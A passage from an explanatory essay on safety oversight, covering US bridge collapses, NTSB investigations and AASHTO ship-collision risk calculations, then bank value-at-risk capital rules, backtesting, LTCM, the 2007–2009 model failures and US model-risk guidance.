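| I-35W, 1 August 2007 | 13 | The plates that connect the members | Guidance on checking them, from January 2008 | 5 months |

The Mianus River Bridge carried Interstate 95 through Greenwich, Connecticut. One of its spans hung at the corners from the neighbouring spans by pins and steel hangers. Road crews had paved over the drains about ten years before the bridge collapsed, so water ran down into the joints. Rust takes up more room than the steel it comes from, and as it built up it gradually pushed a hanger along its pin until the hanger came off. A 100-foot section of motorway then dropped into the river, nine months after inspectors had visited the bridge.

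After the Mianus collapse, the FHWA required states to identify "fracture-critical" members, which are steel parts in tension whose failure would probably bring down all or part of the bridge, and to inspect them more closely. The eyebars of the Silver Bridge were fracture-critical, but the inspection rule that most directly addressed its 1967 failure came twenty-one years later, after a second collapse of the same general kind.

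At Schoharie Creek, in New York State, the piers of a motorway bridge stood on shallow footings in the creek bed. Fast water swirling around a pier digs out the material beneath it, a process engineers call scour. During a spring flood the creek dug a hole under one pier, the pier dropped into it, and two spans fell. Inspectors had visited every year or two since 1968, but no diver had ever examined the footings. The 1988 rules required underwater inspection at least every five years, and the FHWA told states to assess their bridges for scour. In a later federal count, owners listed about 20,900 bridges as liable to become unstable from scour. Inspectors had already observed the problem at 2,671 of them, and engineers had assessed or calculated how deep the water could dig at the other 18,233.

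The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis was a steel truss, with flat gusset plates connecting its members at the joints. At several joints the designers had specified plates half an inch thick, about half of what the loads required. The bridge still stood for forty years, during which the state added a thicker deck and heavier barriers. On the day it collapsed, a contractor had piled sand, gravel and machinery on the deck above the weakest joints.

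Owners must also give each bridge a load rating, a calculation of how much traffic it can safely carry. Engineers left gusset plates out of these calculations because they assumed the plates were stronger than the members they joined. Photographs taken years before the collapse show that some of the plates were bowed, but nobody acted on this. In January 2008 the FHWA advised owners to check the plates, and a year later it published a method for doing so. This was the fastest of the four responses, but it was guidance and did not change the inspection standards.

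### An investigator that cannot make rules

The NTSB investigated all four collapses. Congress set it up inside the Department of Transportation in 1966 and made it fully independent in 1974, partly because it often has to criticise the department's agencies. Its five members publish the evidence, vote on a "probable cause", send recommendations to named organisations and publicly grade the replies. The board cannot write rules, issue fines or order repairs. American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so that companies have less reason to hide things from the board.

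This separation is the main reason people who want an accident investigator for AI so often cite the NTSB. The Tay Bridge inquiry lacked it, because one of its three members had advised the designer on wind. An independent board can blame an owner who broke no rule, as well as the agency that failed to write one. But it relies on others to act on its recommendations, which has allowed long delays in the case of ship collisions.

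### Ships, and a rule for new bridges only

On 9 May 1980 the bulk carrier Summit Venture hit a pier of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Tampa Bay, Florida. About 1,300 feet of the bridge fell into the bay with a bus, a pickup truck and six cars, and 35 people died. The bridge's weakness was that a ship could reach the pier and knock it down, and inspecting the steel more often would not have changed that.

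Engineers already knew about this danger. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) cites a 1979 study of bridge protection that the Coast Guard sponsored. After the Skyway collapse, the NTSB asked the FHWA to develop standards for protecting piers. The FHWA sent the board the study and said that laboratory tests were nearly complete. In December 1984 the board closed its recommendation as acceptably answered, although no standard existed.

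Eleven states and the FHWA paid for the 1988 research project that produced the standard. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), through which the states write their bridge codes, adopted a guide to ship collisions in 1991. It added the guide's method to the main design code in 1994, fourteen years after the collapse.

The method estimates how often ships will bring a bridge down. For each pier and each class of ship, the engineer calculates

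AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

where AF is the annual frequency of collapse, N is the number of such ships that pass in a year, PA is the probability that a ship goes off course, PG is the probability that a stray ship hits the pier, and PC is the probability that the hit brings down the bridge. PF is an adjustment for anything that blocks the ship's path, such as an island or a dolphin, which is a large drum of steel and concrete standing in the water. Adding up the results gives the figure for the whole bridge. AASHTO accepts 0.001, or one collapse in a thousand years, for a typical bridge and 0.0001, one in ten thousand years, for a "critical/essential" one.

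New bridges on the national highway network must meet a requirement based on this method. AASHTO recommended that owners also run the calculation for bridges built before 1991, but neither it nor the FHWA could require them to. The NTSB explains that federal law lets the FHWA demand only one kind of assessment for an existing bridge, the load rating.

There is a reasonable case for treating old bridges differently. The designer of a new bridge can keep the piers away from ships by choosing a longer span, while the piers of an old bridge are already in the water and may cost a great deal to protect. That is a reason not to force every owner to rebuild, but it does not explain why owners were free to skip the calculation. Without the results, nobody could tell which old bridges needed the money most.

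Ship and barge strikes continued after 1991. Barges brought down part of the Queen Isabella Causeway in Texas in 2001, killing eight people, and part of an Interstate 40 bridge in Oklahoma in 2002, killing fourteen. The NTSB discussed AASHTO's method in its report on the Oklahoma collapse, and again after a container ship hit the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge in 2007, but the calculation stayed optional for old bridges.

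### The Key Bridge, 2024

The Francis Scott Key Bridge opened in Baltimore in March 1977. At about 1:25 a.m. on 26 March 2024, the Dali, a container ship 984 feet long, lost electrical power as it approached the bridge. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the blackout to a signal wire. When the shipyard built the Dali, someone fitted the wire's label over its metal tip, which made the tip too thick to go fully into its socket. When the wire lost contact, a circuit breaker opened and cut power to the steering pumps and the main engine's cooling pumps, so the engine shut down automatically.

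The crew restored power in 58 seconds, but it would have taken 10 with the breakers set to automatic. The generators then failed too, because the crew had been supplying their fuel with a pump meant for flushing the pipes, and that pump did not restart by itself after a blackout. About four minutes after the first failure, the ship hit Pier 17 with more than four times the sideways force the pier could withstand.

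About a minute after the first blackout, a pilot on the ship radioed for the bridge to be closed. Police happened to be at both ends because of roadworks, and they cleared the traffic about 48 seconds before the impact. Nobody warned the road crew on the bridge, and six of them died.

Inspectors had examined the Key Bridge in March 2021 and May 2023. They rated its deck and structure as satisfactory, found no deficiencies in the steel members whose failure alone could bring it down, and recorded the pier protection as in place and working properly. These findings may well have been correct. The inspectors were checking that the bridge was still in the condition its builders had left it, but the Panama Canal's expansion in 2016 had brought much larger ships to Baltimore. The Dali hit none of the bridge's four dolphins, which were still in their original positions.

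After the collapse, the NTSB calculated the bridge's annual frequency of collapse, which the owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done. The result was 0.002921, or about once in 342 years. That is 29 times the limit for a critical bridge and nearly three times the limit for a typical one. The two piers beside the shipping channel accounted for 98 percent of the total.

A risk like this is easy to overlook day to day. Ocean-going ships passed under the bridge 3,775 times in 2023, so the chance of a collapse was only about one in 1.3 million per passage. If the annual risk had been constant, the chance of a collapse over the bridge's 47 years would have been about 13 percent. The real figure was lower, because earlier ships were smaller. A single collapse is compatible with a wide range of probabilities, so it does not prove the calculation right. But someone could have measured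 the traffic, the width of the channel and the strength of the piers before March 2024.

In the board's view, Maryland would have known that the bridge was over the limit if it had done the calculation. The minutes of Baltimore's harbour safety committee suggest that officials already knew the bridge was vulnerable to ships. As the NTSB recounts, a state transport official told the committee in March 2006 that AASHTO's guide did not apply to the area's bridges because they were all built before 1991. The authority's representative said that the Key Bridge was not designed to withstand a large ship. Pier protection then appeared on the committee's to-do lists for years. Maryland's highway administration had also sat on the committee that developed the guide's 2009 edition, according to the NTSB's summary of its final board meeting.

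In 1980, the year of the Skyway collapse, the container ship Blue Nagoya lost its steering about 600 yards from the Key Bridge and hit the same pier that the Dali later hit. The timber and concrete fender stopped the ship, which weighed about a tenth as much as the Dali, and the pier had only minor damage. The authority rebuilt the fender to its original design.

Officials had a warning, a method for calculating the risk, and minutes showing that their committee had discussed the subject eighteen years earlier. But they had not calculated the risk and were not required to. A calculation might not have been enough, given how long the subject stayed on the committee's lists. Some owners acted without waiting for a collapse. After ships hit the Delaware Memorial Bridge, its owner commissioned studies in 2019 and then ordered eight dolphins, each 80 feet across, for $90 million to $100 million.

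The NTSB warns that such costs do not carry over directly from one bridge to another, but a rough comparison shows why it is useful to calculate a bridge's risk. Replacing the Key Bridge will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. At a risk of 0.002921 a year, the expected loss was about $13 million to $15 million annually, excluding deaths and the port's closure. Dolphins at the Delaware price would have paid for themselves in six to eight years if they had removed the whole risk. For a bridge exactly at the critical limit, the expected loss would be about half a million dollars a year, and the same dolphins would be hard to justify on cost alone.

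The Maryland Transportation Authority maintains that the Dali was solely at fault for the collapse, according to CBS News' *Loose wire on ship may have led to Baltimore Key Bridge collision*. It also told the trade magazine Equipment World that the federal government had approved the bridge and that the bridge complied with its permits. The board agrees that the ship caused the collision. Its finding of probable cause lists the loose wire first, and the lack of protection for the bridge as a contributing cause of the collapse and the deaths. The authority is also right that it broke no rule, but that does not show the rules were adequate.

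### What owners have done since

In March 2025, before issuing its final report, the NTSB published a list of other bridges that might be at risk. It started with 176 bridges that the FHWA had identified over waterways used by ocean-going ships. The board kept those that were built before 1996, stood at least 80 feet above the water and had piers in it, then added six Army Corps of Engineers bridges, for a total of 101. Enough large ships passed under 72 of them to matter. The owners of only four of those 72 had made a recent assessment and were acting on it. The other 68 included the Golden Gate and Brooklyn bridges.

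The board urged the 30 owners to do the calculation and, where a bridge was over the limit, to plan how to reduce the risk. The NTSB's *Summary of Bridge Owner Responses to Safety Recommendations H-25-3 and H-25-4* gives the position on 25 November 2025:

| Result | Bridges |
|---|---|
| Over AASHTO's limit | 14 |
| Under the limit | 22 |
| Calculation in progress | 32 |

The 14 include both spans of Maryland's Bay Bridge, the Benjamin Franklin and Walt Whitman bridges in Philadelphia, and five bridges in Louisiana. The owners reported these results, and the NTSB did not check them. The board's final report lists the New Jersey Turnpike Authority as under the limit, but its later summary lists the authority's Newark Bay Bridge as over it. The new Sunshine Skyway passed. Florida opened it in the 1980s, before AASHTO's guide existed, with islands around the main piers and dolphins up to 60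 feet across.

Thirty-four years after AASHTO first recommended these calculations, the owners of only four of the 72 bridges had done one recently enough to satisfy the board. Owners then finished 36 within about eight months of the board's request, although the law had not changed. Six deaths and a published list of names prompted owners to act when a recommendation in a technical guide had not, though some may have started work as soon as the Key Bridge fell, as Maryland did for the Bay Bridge.

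The board also asked the FHWA to form a team with the Coast Guard and the Army Corps to advise owners. All three agreed, and in its final report the NTSB rated their progress as acceptable but unfinished. In November 2025 it made new requests, asking the FHWA to study sensors that detect a stray ship or bridge movement, AASHTO to add advice on warning systems for drivers, and 20 owners to consider installing such systems. None of these recommendations requires owners of old bridges to calculate the risk, and the board has no power to require it.

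### What the inspection standards achieved

Nobody can say how many collapses the inspection standards have prevented. The country kept no reliable national count before 1967 to compare with later figures, and steel, traffic and design methods have changed since. The share of bridges that inspectors class as structurally deficient fell from about 20 percent in the early 1990s to about 7 percent in the early 2020s. This is encouraging, although the FHWA narrowed the definition in 2018. The measure also depends on what inspectors look at, and the Key Bridge was still rated satisfactory when it collapsed.

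The data on bridge failures are patchy, but they show the main causes. Kumalasari Wardhana and Fabian Hadipriono studied more than 500 American bridge failures between 1989 and 2000 and attributed almost 53 percent to floods and scour, with a peak during the Midwestern floods of 1993. Overloading and impacts from lorries, ships and trains accounted for another 20 percent. In 2015 Wesley Cook and colleagues used New York State's records to estimate that about one American bridge in 4,700 collapses each year, from any cause. The NTSB's estimate of the Key Bridge's annual risk of collapse from ship strikes alone was almost fourteen times that rate.

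These figures suggest that periodic inspection is best at finding slow decay in parts that people can see. It helps less with floods and collisions, where the load comes from outside and may change faster than the bridge does. Even with decay, inspection works only if owners act on what inspectors find. On 28 January 2022 the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed into a park, injuring several people but killing nobody. The NTSB found that inspectors had reported corrosion and blocked drains for years, but the city, which owned the bridge, had not made the repairs.

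## Value at risk: a bank risk measure that failed in 2007–2009

Large banks calculate their risk of trading losses every day, whereas the owner of an old bridge could leave the risk of a ship collision uncalculated. Since 1998, supervisors have let banks use the results to set their own safety margin of capital. This capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything.

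The usual measure is value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio will not exceed over a set period with a stated probability. If L is the loss over the period and α is the probability, VaR is the amount for which

P(L ≤ VaR) = α

The simplest way to calculate it is to assume that changes in value follow a bell curve, or normal distribution, centred on zero. Then

VaR = z × σ × V

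where V is the value of the portfolio, σ is its daily volatility (the standard deviation of its daily percentage changes) and z is the number of standard deviations that goes with the chosen probability. For 99 percent, z is 2.33.

If daily returns follow a bell curve, a $100 million portfolio with a daily volatility of 1 percent has a one-day 99 percent VaR of 2.33 × 0.01 × $100 million, or $2.33 million. The bank should lose less than that, or make money, on 99 days out of 100. Many banks don't assume a bell curve and instead calculate what today's portfolio would have lost on each of the past few hundred days. With 250 days of prices, the 99 percent VaR falls between the second-worst and third-worst losses. Both methods assume that the near future will resemble the period the data come from.

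The 99 percent VaR is the loss at which the worst 1 percent of days begins, but it doesn't measure how bad those days are. If it is $5 million, the loss on one of those days might be $6 million or $500 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, warned them about this in *Risk Management of Financial Derivatives and Bank Trading Activities* (1999).

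A trader can exploit this gap. Suppose he sells insurance against an event that happens on one trading day in 250 and costs the bank $100 million, and he collects a small premium on every other day. The chance of a loss on any day is 0.4 percent, which is below 1 percent, so the 99 percent VaR is zero. If he sold ten times as much insurance, the VaR would still be zero.

### Capital from the banks' own models

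Several investment banks built VaR systems in the 1980s, according to *Risk Management and Regulation* (Adrian, 2018), and JP Morgan released its system, RiskMetrics, in 1994. Regulators adopted VaR later. The Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, had set minimum capital in 1988 at 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. That accord covered the risk that borrowers fail to repay, but not the risk that market prices fall. In 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, and banks asked to use their own models instead.

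The committee agreed. The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the terms, which supervisors were to apply by the end of 1997. A bank that used its own model had to calculate VaR every day at 99 percent, for a price move equivalent to ten trading days, from at least a year of data. Its capital charge was

max(yesterday's VaR, 3 × average VaR over the past 60 trading days)

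Banks could convert a one-day VaR to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. For the $100 million portfolio, the one-day VaR of $2.33 million becomes a ten-day VaR of about $7.4 million, and the multiplier of three gives a charge of about $22 million.

The multiplier works like a bridge designer's factor of safety. If prices followed the bell curve, it would be far larger than necessary. A ten-day loss of $22 million is about seven standard deviations, which on a bell curve would happen less than once in the age of the universe. Many banks complained that the multiplier was too high, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one. The committee replied that prices make extreme moves more often than the bell curve predicts, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that models cannot properly capture exceptional events.

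Brown, McGourty and Schuermann point out in *Model Risk and the Great Financial Crisis* (2015) that the term "model risk" does not appear in the amendment. The committee still understood the problem well. It chose a round number because it could not measure how wrong the models might be.

Adrian places the amendment after the stock-market crash of 1987, the failure of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert and the near failure of Salomon Brothers. None of these events happened because of a faulty VaR model. The amendment was partly a reaction to past market losses, but its safeguards against bad models were anticipatory.

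The Basel Committee (1996) reported in a December press release that banks' own models would generally produce a lower capital charge than the standard formula, which gave banks a reason to use them. The committee regarded the lower charge as a fair reward for spreading risks and building good models. But it also gave banks a reason to prefer models that understate risk, so supervisors needed a way to detect such models.

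The committee also knew about a gap in the models. Banks had given it little evidence that their models captured the risks of individual debt securities, such as a default by the issuer. It let banks model these risks anyway, provided that the charge was at least half of what the standard formula required.

### Counting the bad days

Banks check a VaR model by backtesting, which compares each day's VaR with the bank's actual gain or loss. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), banks count the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, about a year. A correct 99 percent model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average (250 × 0.01).

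If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the chances for ten or more gives 0.025 percent, or about one in 4,000. The committee divided the possible results into zones:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if the model is right |
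|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89.2% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% |

In the yellow zone the bank can try to persuade its supervisor that it was unlucky. In the red zone the supervisor should raise the multiplier automatically and make the bank start improving its model.

A year of data is too little to separate good models from bad ones reliably. A model whose VaR covers only 98 percent of days will produce, on average, twice as many exceptions as it should, yet by the committee's figures it lands in the green zone in 44 percent of years. Even a model that covers only 97 percent of days reaches the red zone in just 22 percent of years. The committee used three zones because, as it admitted, no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also rejecting many good ones.

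The assumption that days are independent is also weak, because bad days come in clusters. The committee foresaw that a single sudden change in the markets could cause many exceptions, and it allowed supervisors to be more lenient in extraordinary cases. Even without leniency, the penalty was modest. Raising the multiplier from three to four increases the charge by a third, and the increase comes after the bank has already lost the money.

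### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund in Connecticut, nearly collapsed during the amendment's first year. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment pools for wealthy clients and institutions. LTCM's partners included some of the best-known figures in financial economics, and the fund had returned about 40 percent a year in 1995 and 1996.

Much of LTCM's business consisted of bets that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together. For example, it might buy corporate bonds, sell borrowed US government bonds, and profit if the gap in their yields narrowed. Each trade made little, so the fund borrowed heavily to make many of them. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors at the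 end of 1997, which left $4.8 billion of capital, but did not reduce its positions. The report puts its assets at more than $125 billion, over 25 times its capital. At that ratio, a 4 percent fall in the assets wipes out the capital unless gains elsewhere offset it.

LTCM used VaR to decide how much capital it needed. Brown and colleagues cite an example from Philippe Jorion, an expert on VaR. For a typical trade, the fund assumed a correlation of about 96 percent between corporate and government bonds, which gave a monthly volatility of about 8 percent. If the correlation fell to 85 percent, the volatility would rise to about 19 percent. The correlation had been as low as 75 percent in 1992, six years before the fund nearly collapsed, but the fund had based its assumptions on a shorter and calmer period. It also assumed that it could always sell its holdings.

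On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt. Frightened investors everywhere sold risky assets and bought safe ones, so the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow grew wider in many markets at once. The fund had spread its money over many countries, but it was making much the same bet in all of them. It lost $1.8 billion in August, which left $2.3 billion of capital to support the same $125 billion of assets, a ratio of more than 50 to 1. Its positions were so large that it could not sell them without pushing prices further against itself.

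LTCM estimated that its 17 largest trading partners could lose a total of $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted. On 23 September, fourteen of the banks and securities firms it dealt with agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in return for 90 percent of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks and encouraged a deal, but the firms supplied the money.

The Working Group, which included the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, concluded that risk models had to go beyond VaR based only on recent prices. Yet it left the Basel method in place. It recommended that regulators require rigorous backtesting "consistent with the Basle approach", along with stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses from an extreme event. Most of its other proposals concerned disclosure by hedge funds and more careful lending to them. This made some sense, because the capital rules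 did not apply to LTCM and the Working Group saw the main problem as borrowing that the fund's lenders had failed to limit.

The banks' own models also appeared to hold up during the panic of late 1998. The Basel Committee's *Performance of Models-Based Capital Charges for Market Risk* (1999) reports a survey of more than 40 banks in nine countries during the second half of that year. Almost half had no exceptions, and only three had more than four. No bank lost more over any ten days than the capital it had to hold against market risk. The committee warned that the evidence was anecdotal and covered too short a time for strong conclusions, but these results probably help explain why nobody rushed to rewrite the rule.

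However, the result was partly due to the rescue. Some of the firms that took part had expected to lose $300 million to $500 million each if LTCM defaulted, and a fire sale of its positions would have caused further losses. The committee's survey therefore covered a near miss, which regulators took partly as proof that the margin was big enough.

### The models in 2007–2009

The next test began in the summer of 2007, when losses spread through securities backed by American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit). *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*, in FX Markets, and *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, in Risk magazine, collected the exceptions that banks reported for that quarter. Some banks published VaR at 95 percent instead of 99, so even a correct model would be expected to produce more exceptions for them.

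| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions, third quarter of 2007 | Expected in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

In three months, UBS, the largest Swiss bank, had enough exceptions to put it well into the red zone, even though the threshold is set for a whole year. If days were independent, the chance of so many exceptions with a correct model would be less than one in a trillion. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse said that it would build higher correlations into its models.

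These were the first exceptions at UBS since 1998. A correct model would have produced about twenty in the eight years from 1999 to 2006, and the chance of it producing none is about two in a billion. So the UBS figures had been wrong for years before the crisis, though in the cautious direction. This may be partly because banks could include fees in their daily results. In the 1998 survey, fee income had hidden some losses. Zero exceptions counts as a perfect score in backtesting, so the results gave supervisors no reason to ask what the model was measuring.

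Lehman had three exceptions, the number a good model should produce, and went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule*, another article in Risk, concludes from the crisis that exceptions cannot predict which banks will fail. That is reasonable, because backtesting covers one-day trading losses, and a bank can also fail because its loans go bad or its lenders withdraw. Supervisors had nevertheless relied on exceptions as an early warning.

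Jorion puts UBS's 2007 losses on mortgage-backed securities at $19 billion. In 2008 the bank had a net loss of 20.9 billion Swiss francs and acknowledged that its risk controls had failed, according to *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission investigated, and its *UBS Subprime Report* (2008) found that the bank had not recognised major risks until the crisis was under way.

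The models missed so much for several reasons. The years before 2007 were calm, so VaR estimates based on them were low. The ten-day horizon relied on banks being able to sell their holdings quickly, but buyers for mortgage securities disappeared. Adrian notes that banks had added stress tests based on past crises, but these usually went back only to the 1990s, and 2008 was worse than any crisis they covered.

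The securities were also hard to model. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and divided the pool into slices, with the lowest slice taking losses first. Brown and colleagues describe one slice that made up 0.7 percent of its pool. Its owner lost nothing until the pool's losses reached the slice, but further losses of 0.7 percent of the pool would then wipe it out. The price of such a security may barely move until shortly before it becomes worthless, so past prices may not show the risk, which is the same problem as with the trader's insurance.

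Banks commonly used a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely many borrowers were to default together. It held the correlation between borrowers constant. Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, warned investment banks before the crisis that the formula was unsuitable for valuing these securities or managing their risk. Brown and colleagues quote this from a 2009 magazine article, so it is a later recollection. The Basel Committee's 1996 list is better evidence of what people knew, because the committee published it eleven years before the losses.

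Brown and colleagues also looked at 16 institutions that had published estimates of the capital they needed to survive a very bad year. Twelve lost less than their estimate, and four lost 1.5 to 2 times their estimate. Banks typically set these estimates so that the chance of exceeding them in a year was about 0.05 percent. If the models had been correct, the expected number of institutions to exceed their estimates would have been 0.008 rather than four.

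Supervisors had approved these models, so the banks broke no capital rule by using them. The failure was like that of a bridge that collapses even though it was built to code.

### Stressed value at risk and expected shortfall

The Basel Committee revised the rule in July 2009, two years after the first big losses. Banks had to calculate a second figure, stressed VaR, which applies the price changes from a year of severe stress, such as 2008, to today's portfolio. The capital charge became the old charge plus a similar one for stressed VaR, also with a multiplier of at least three. A separate charge covered the default risk that the committee had worried about in 1996. The deadline was postponed from the end of 2010 to the end of 2011, and American banks did not have to comply until 2013.

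If volatility in the stress period was 3 percent a day, the ten-day stressed VaR of the $100 million portfolio is about $22 million, and three times that is $66 million. Adding this to the old charge of $22 million gives $88 million, four times as much. The bank has to hold this amount even when markets are calm. But stressed VaR is still only a threshold, so the trader who sells insurance against a rare disaster can show a VaR of zero if the disaster is rare enough in the stress data.

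In January 2016 the committee replaced both figures with expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst cases. At 97.5 percent it is

ES = average of L over the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes

The insurance trader's bank loses $100 million on 0.4 percent of all days, and those days fall within that 2.5 percent. The average loss over the 2.5 percent is therefore 0.4/2.5 × $100 million, or $16 million, whereas VaR showed no loss. If he sells ten times as much insurance, the average rises to $160 million.

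The committee chose 97.5 percent so that the switch would change little for ordinary portfolios. If losses follow a bell curve, ES at 97.5 percent is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for VaR at 99 percent. ES is noticeably higher only when extreme losses are larger than the bell curve implies. The new rule also bases ES on a period of stress and assumes that a bank needs longer to get out of assets that are hard to sell, up to 120 days for some.

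Expected shortfall (ES) is harder to check than value at risk (VaR). ES is the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days, or about six days in a year of 250, so one extreme loss can dominate it. Supervisors therefore still count exceptions, the days when losses exceed VaR. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance* (2019) carried this backtesting framework over into the consolidated Basel rules, so the test that UBS passed for eight years remains in use even though the capital measure it came with has been replaced. ES also depends on the bank's model being sound, which is covered by separate guidance on how banks must check their models.

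The committee cannot make law, and governments have been slow to adopt the new standard, which it revised in 2019. In 2025 the European Commission moved the start of the EU's version to January 2027. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority chose the same date and proposed giving banks that use their own models another year. American regulators published a proposal in July 2023 but decided to rewrite it after banks objected. On those timetables, banks in all three places are still calculating their capital from VaR and stressed VaR in October 2026.

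### Selling at the same time

VaR rises when markets become volatile, so a bank that limits its VaR then has to sell assets, as Adrian explains with the example of a bond portfolio. If the bank with the $100 million portfolio caps its VaR at $2.33 million and volatility doubles, it must sell half the portfolio. If twenty banks hold similar portfolios and use similar models, they will together try to sell $1 billion of assets at once. These sales push prices down and volatility up, which raises VaR again and forces the banks to sell more. A limit that protects one bank can make the whole market less safe, and critics object that regulators increase this danger by giving every bank the same measure.

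Campbell found in *The risk of value-at-risk* that VaR rose sharply at the leading banks during 2008, most of all in the last quarter. Capital charges based on VaR therefore rise when banks can least afford them.

Defenders of the rule can answer that the capital charge moves much more slowly than a bank's internal limit. If volatility triples overnight, yesterday's VaR equals three times the old average, so the charge does not jump. The charge then climbs by about 3 percent of its original level each day as the 60-day average catches up, and takes 60 trading days to triple. A bank's own limit may force it to sell the same afternoon, and banks had such limit systems before regulators adopted VaR.

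Stressed VaR dampens the movement further because current volatility does not affect it. In the earlier example, if volatility triples and stays there, the total charge rises by 50 percent, from $88 million to $132 million. Under the 1996 rule it would have risen by 200 percent. This only partly answers the objection, because most banks have the same crisis in mind when they choose a stress period, so the charge may still steer them towards the same assets.

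Supervisors can also suspend the rule. When the pandemic hit markets in early 2020, Credit Suisse's VaR almost quadrupled in a quarter, to $103 million. finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike* reports that neither Credit Suisse nor UBS had to hold the extra capital that a higher VaR would normally have required. The relief reduced the pressure on both banks to sell into a falling market, but it also gave them reason to expect the same treatment in the next crisis.

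## Supervising bank models: the US guidance of 2000, 2011 and 2026

A bank with a bad model may hold too little capital, whichever risk measure the capital rules use. American supervisors therefore have separate guidance on how banks should check their models. They issued it in 2000, widened it in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. Besides value at risk (VaR) models, it covers the models banks use to decide who gets a loan, price securities and estimate how quickly savers might withdraw their deposits.

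Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Even a sound model can do harm if someone uses it for a job it was not built for, as Thomas Bouch did when he reused the Forth's wind pressure for the Tay Bridge.

### How a bank checks a model

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gives the fullest account of the method. It divides validation, the checking of a model, into three parts. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts how many of its mortgage customers will default in the next year.

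Before the bank uses the model, a reviewer examines its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the theory, data and assumptions suit the job. If the developers used only data from years when house prices rose, the reviewer should find out what the model predicts when prices fall. The reviewer also changes the inputs slightly, because a large jump in the prediction after a small change suggests the model is unstable.

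Monitoring starts once the model is in use. Staff check that the data are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without permission and that the bank has not started using the model for a new kind of customer. They compare the model's predictions with those of another model. They also count how often loan officers override the bank's model, since frequent overrides suggest it needs revision.

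Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Backtesting VaR is one form of it. If the model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 customers will default, the bank expects 200 defaults. If customers default independently, defaults would exceed 240 by chance in only about one year in 400. A total of 300 suggests a fault in the model, but it might also reflect a recession in which many people lost their jobs at once. The reviewer has to work out which, and whether the model should have allowed for a recession.

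A bank needs all three parts because each misses some problems. A bank that relied on outcomes analysis alone would have approved UBS's VaR model, which had no exceptions for eight years before it failed in 2007.

All of this depends on what the guidance calls "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to force changes. The reviewer must know enough about both the mathematics and the business to find a weak assumption. She should not have built the model or have a stake in whether it passes, and her pay should depend on the quality of her reviews. She also needs the authority to stop the bank from using the model, the kind of authority that nobody at the Quebec Bridge had over Theodore Cooper. In practice, she needs a boss senior enough to win an argument with the head of a trading desk.

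Complaints from a model's users are a poor substitute. The Federal Reserve and OCC pointed out that users are less likely to question a result that works in their favour. A trader, for example, has little reason to complain about a model that understates his risk.

### Where the guidance came from

The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a nine-page bulletin, already contained the core of this method. It asked national banks to have their models independently reviewed, compare them with other models, and compare their predictions with events. It also described a danger that became important twelve years later: a small change in a model's assumptions can hide a trading loss or bring a bank back within a risk limit, and senior managers are unlikely to notice. The OCC therefore wanted banks to submit every change for independent review.

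The bulletin was partly a reaction to failures. The OCC had seen several cases in which wrong estimates, or too much faith in a model's results, had seriously hurt a bank's profits and reputation. It had seen many more in which a bank escaped a large loss only by luck. But it named no banks and gave no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how serious these cases were. In remarks at a workshop, the OCC gave a reason other than failure, describing the bulletin as a response to "the growing importance of modeling in banking". The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had nearly collapsed twenty months before the bulletin, but the only evidence for a link is the timing.

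On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance. The OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011) replaced the earlier bulletin with this guidance. The 21-page guidance covered how banks develop, use and govern models as well as how they validate them. Banks were to keep a list of their models and review each one at least once a year.

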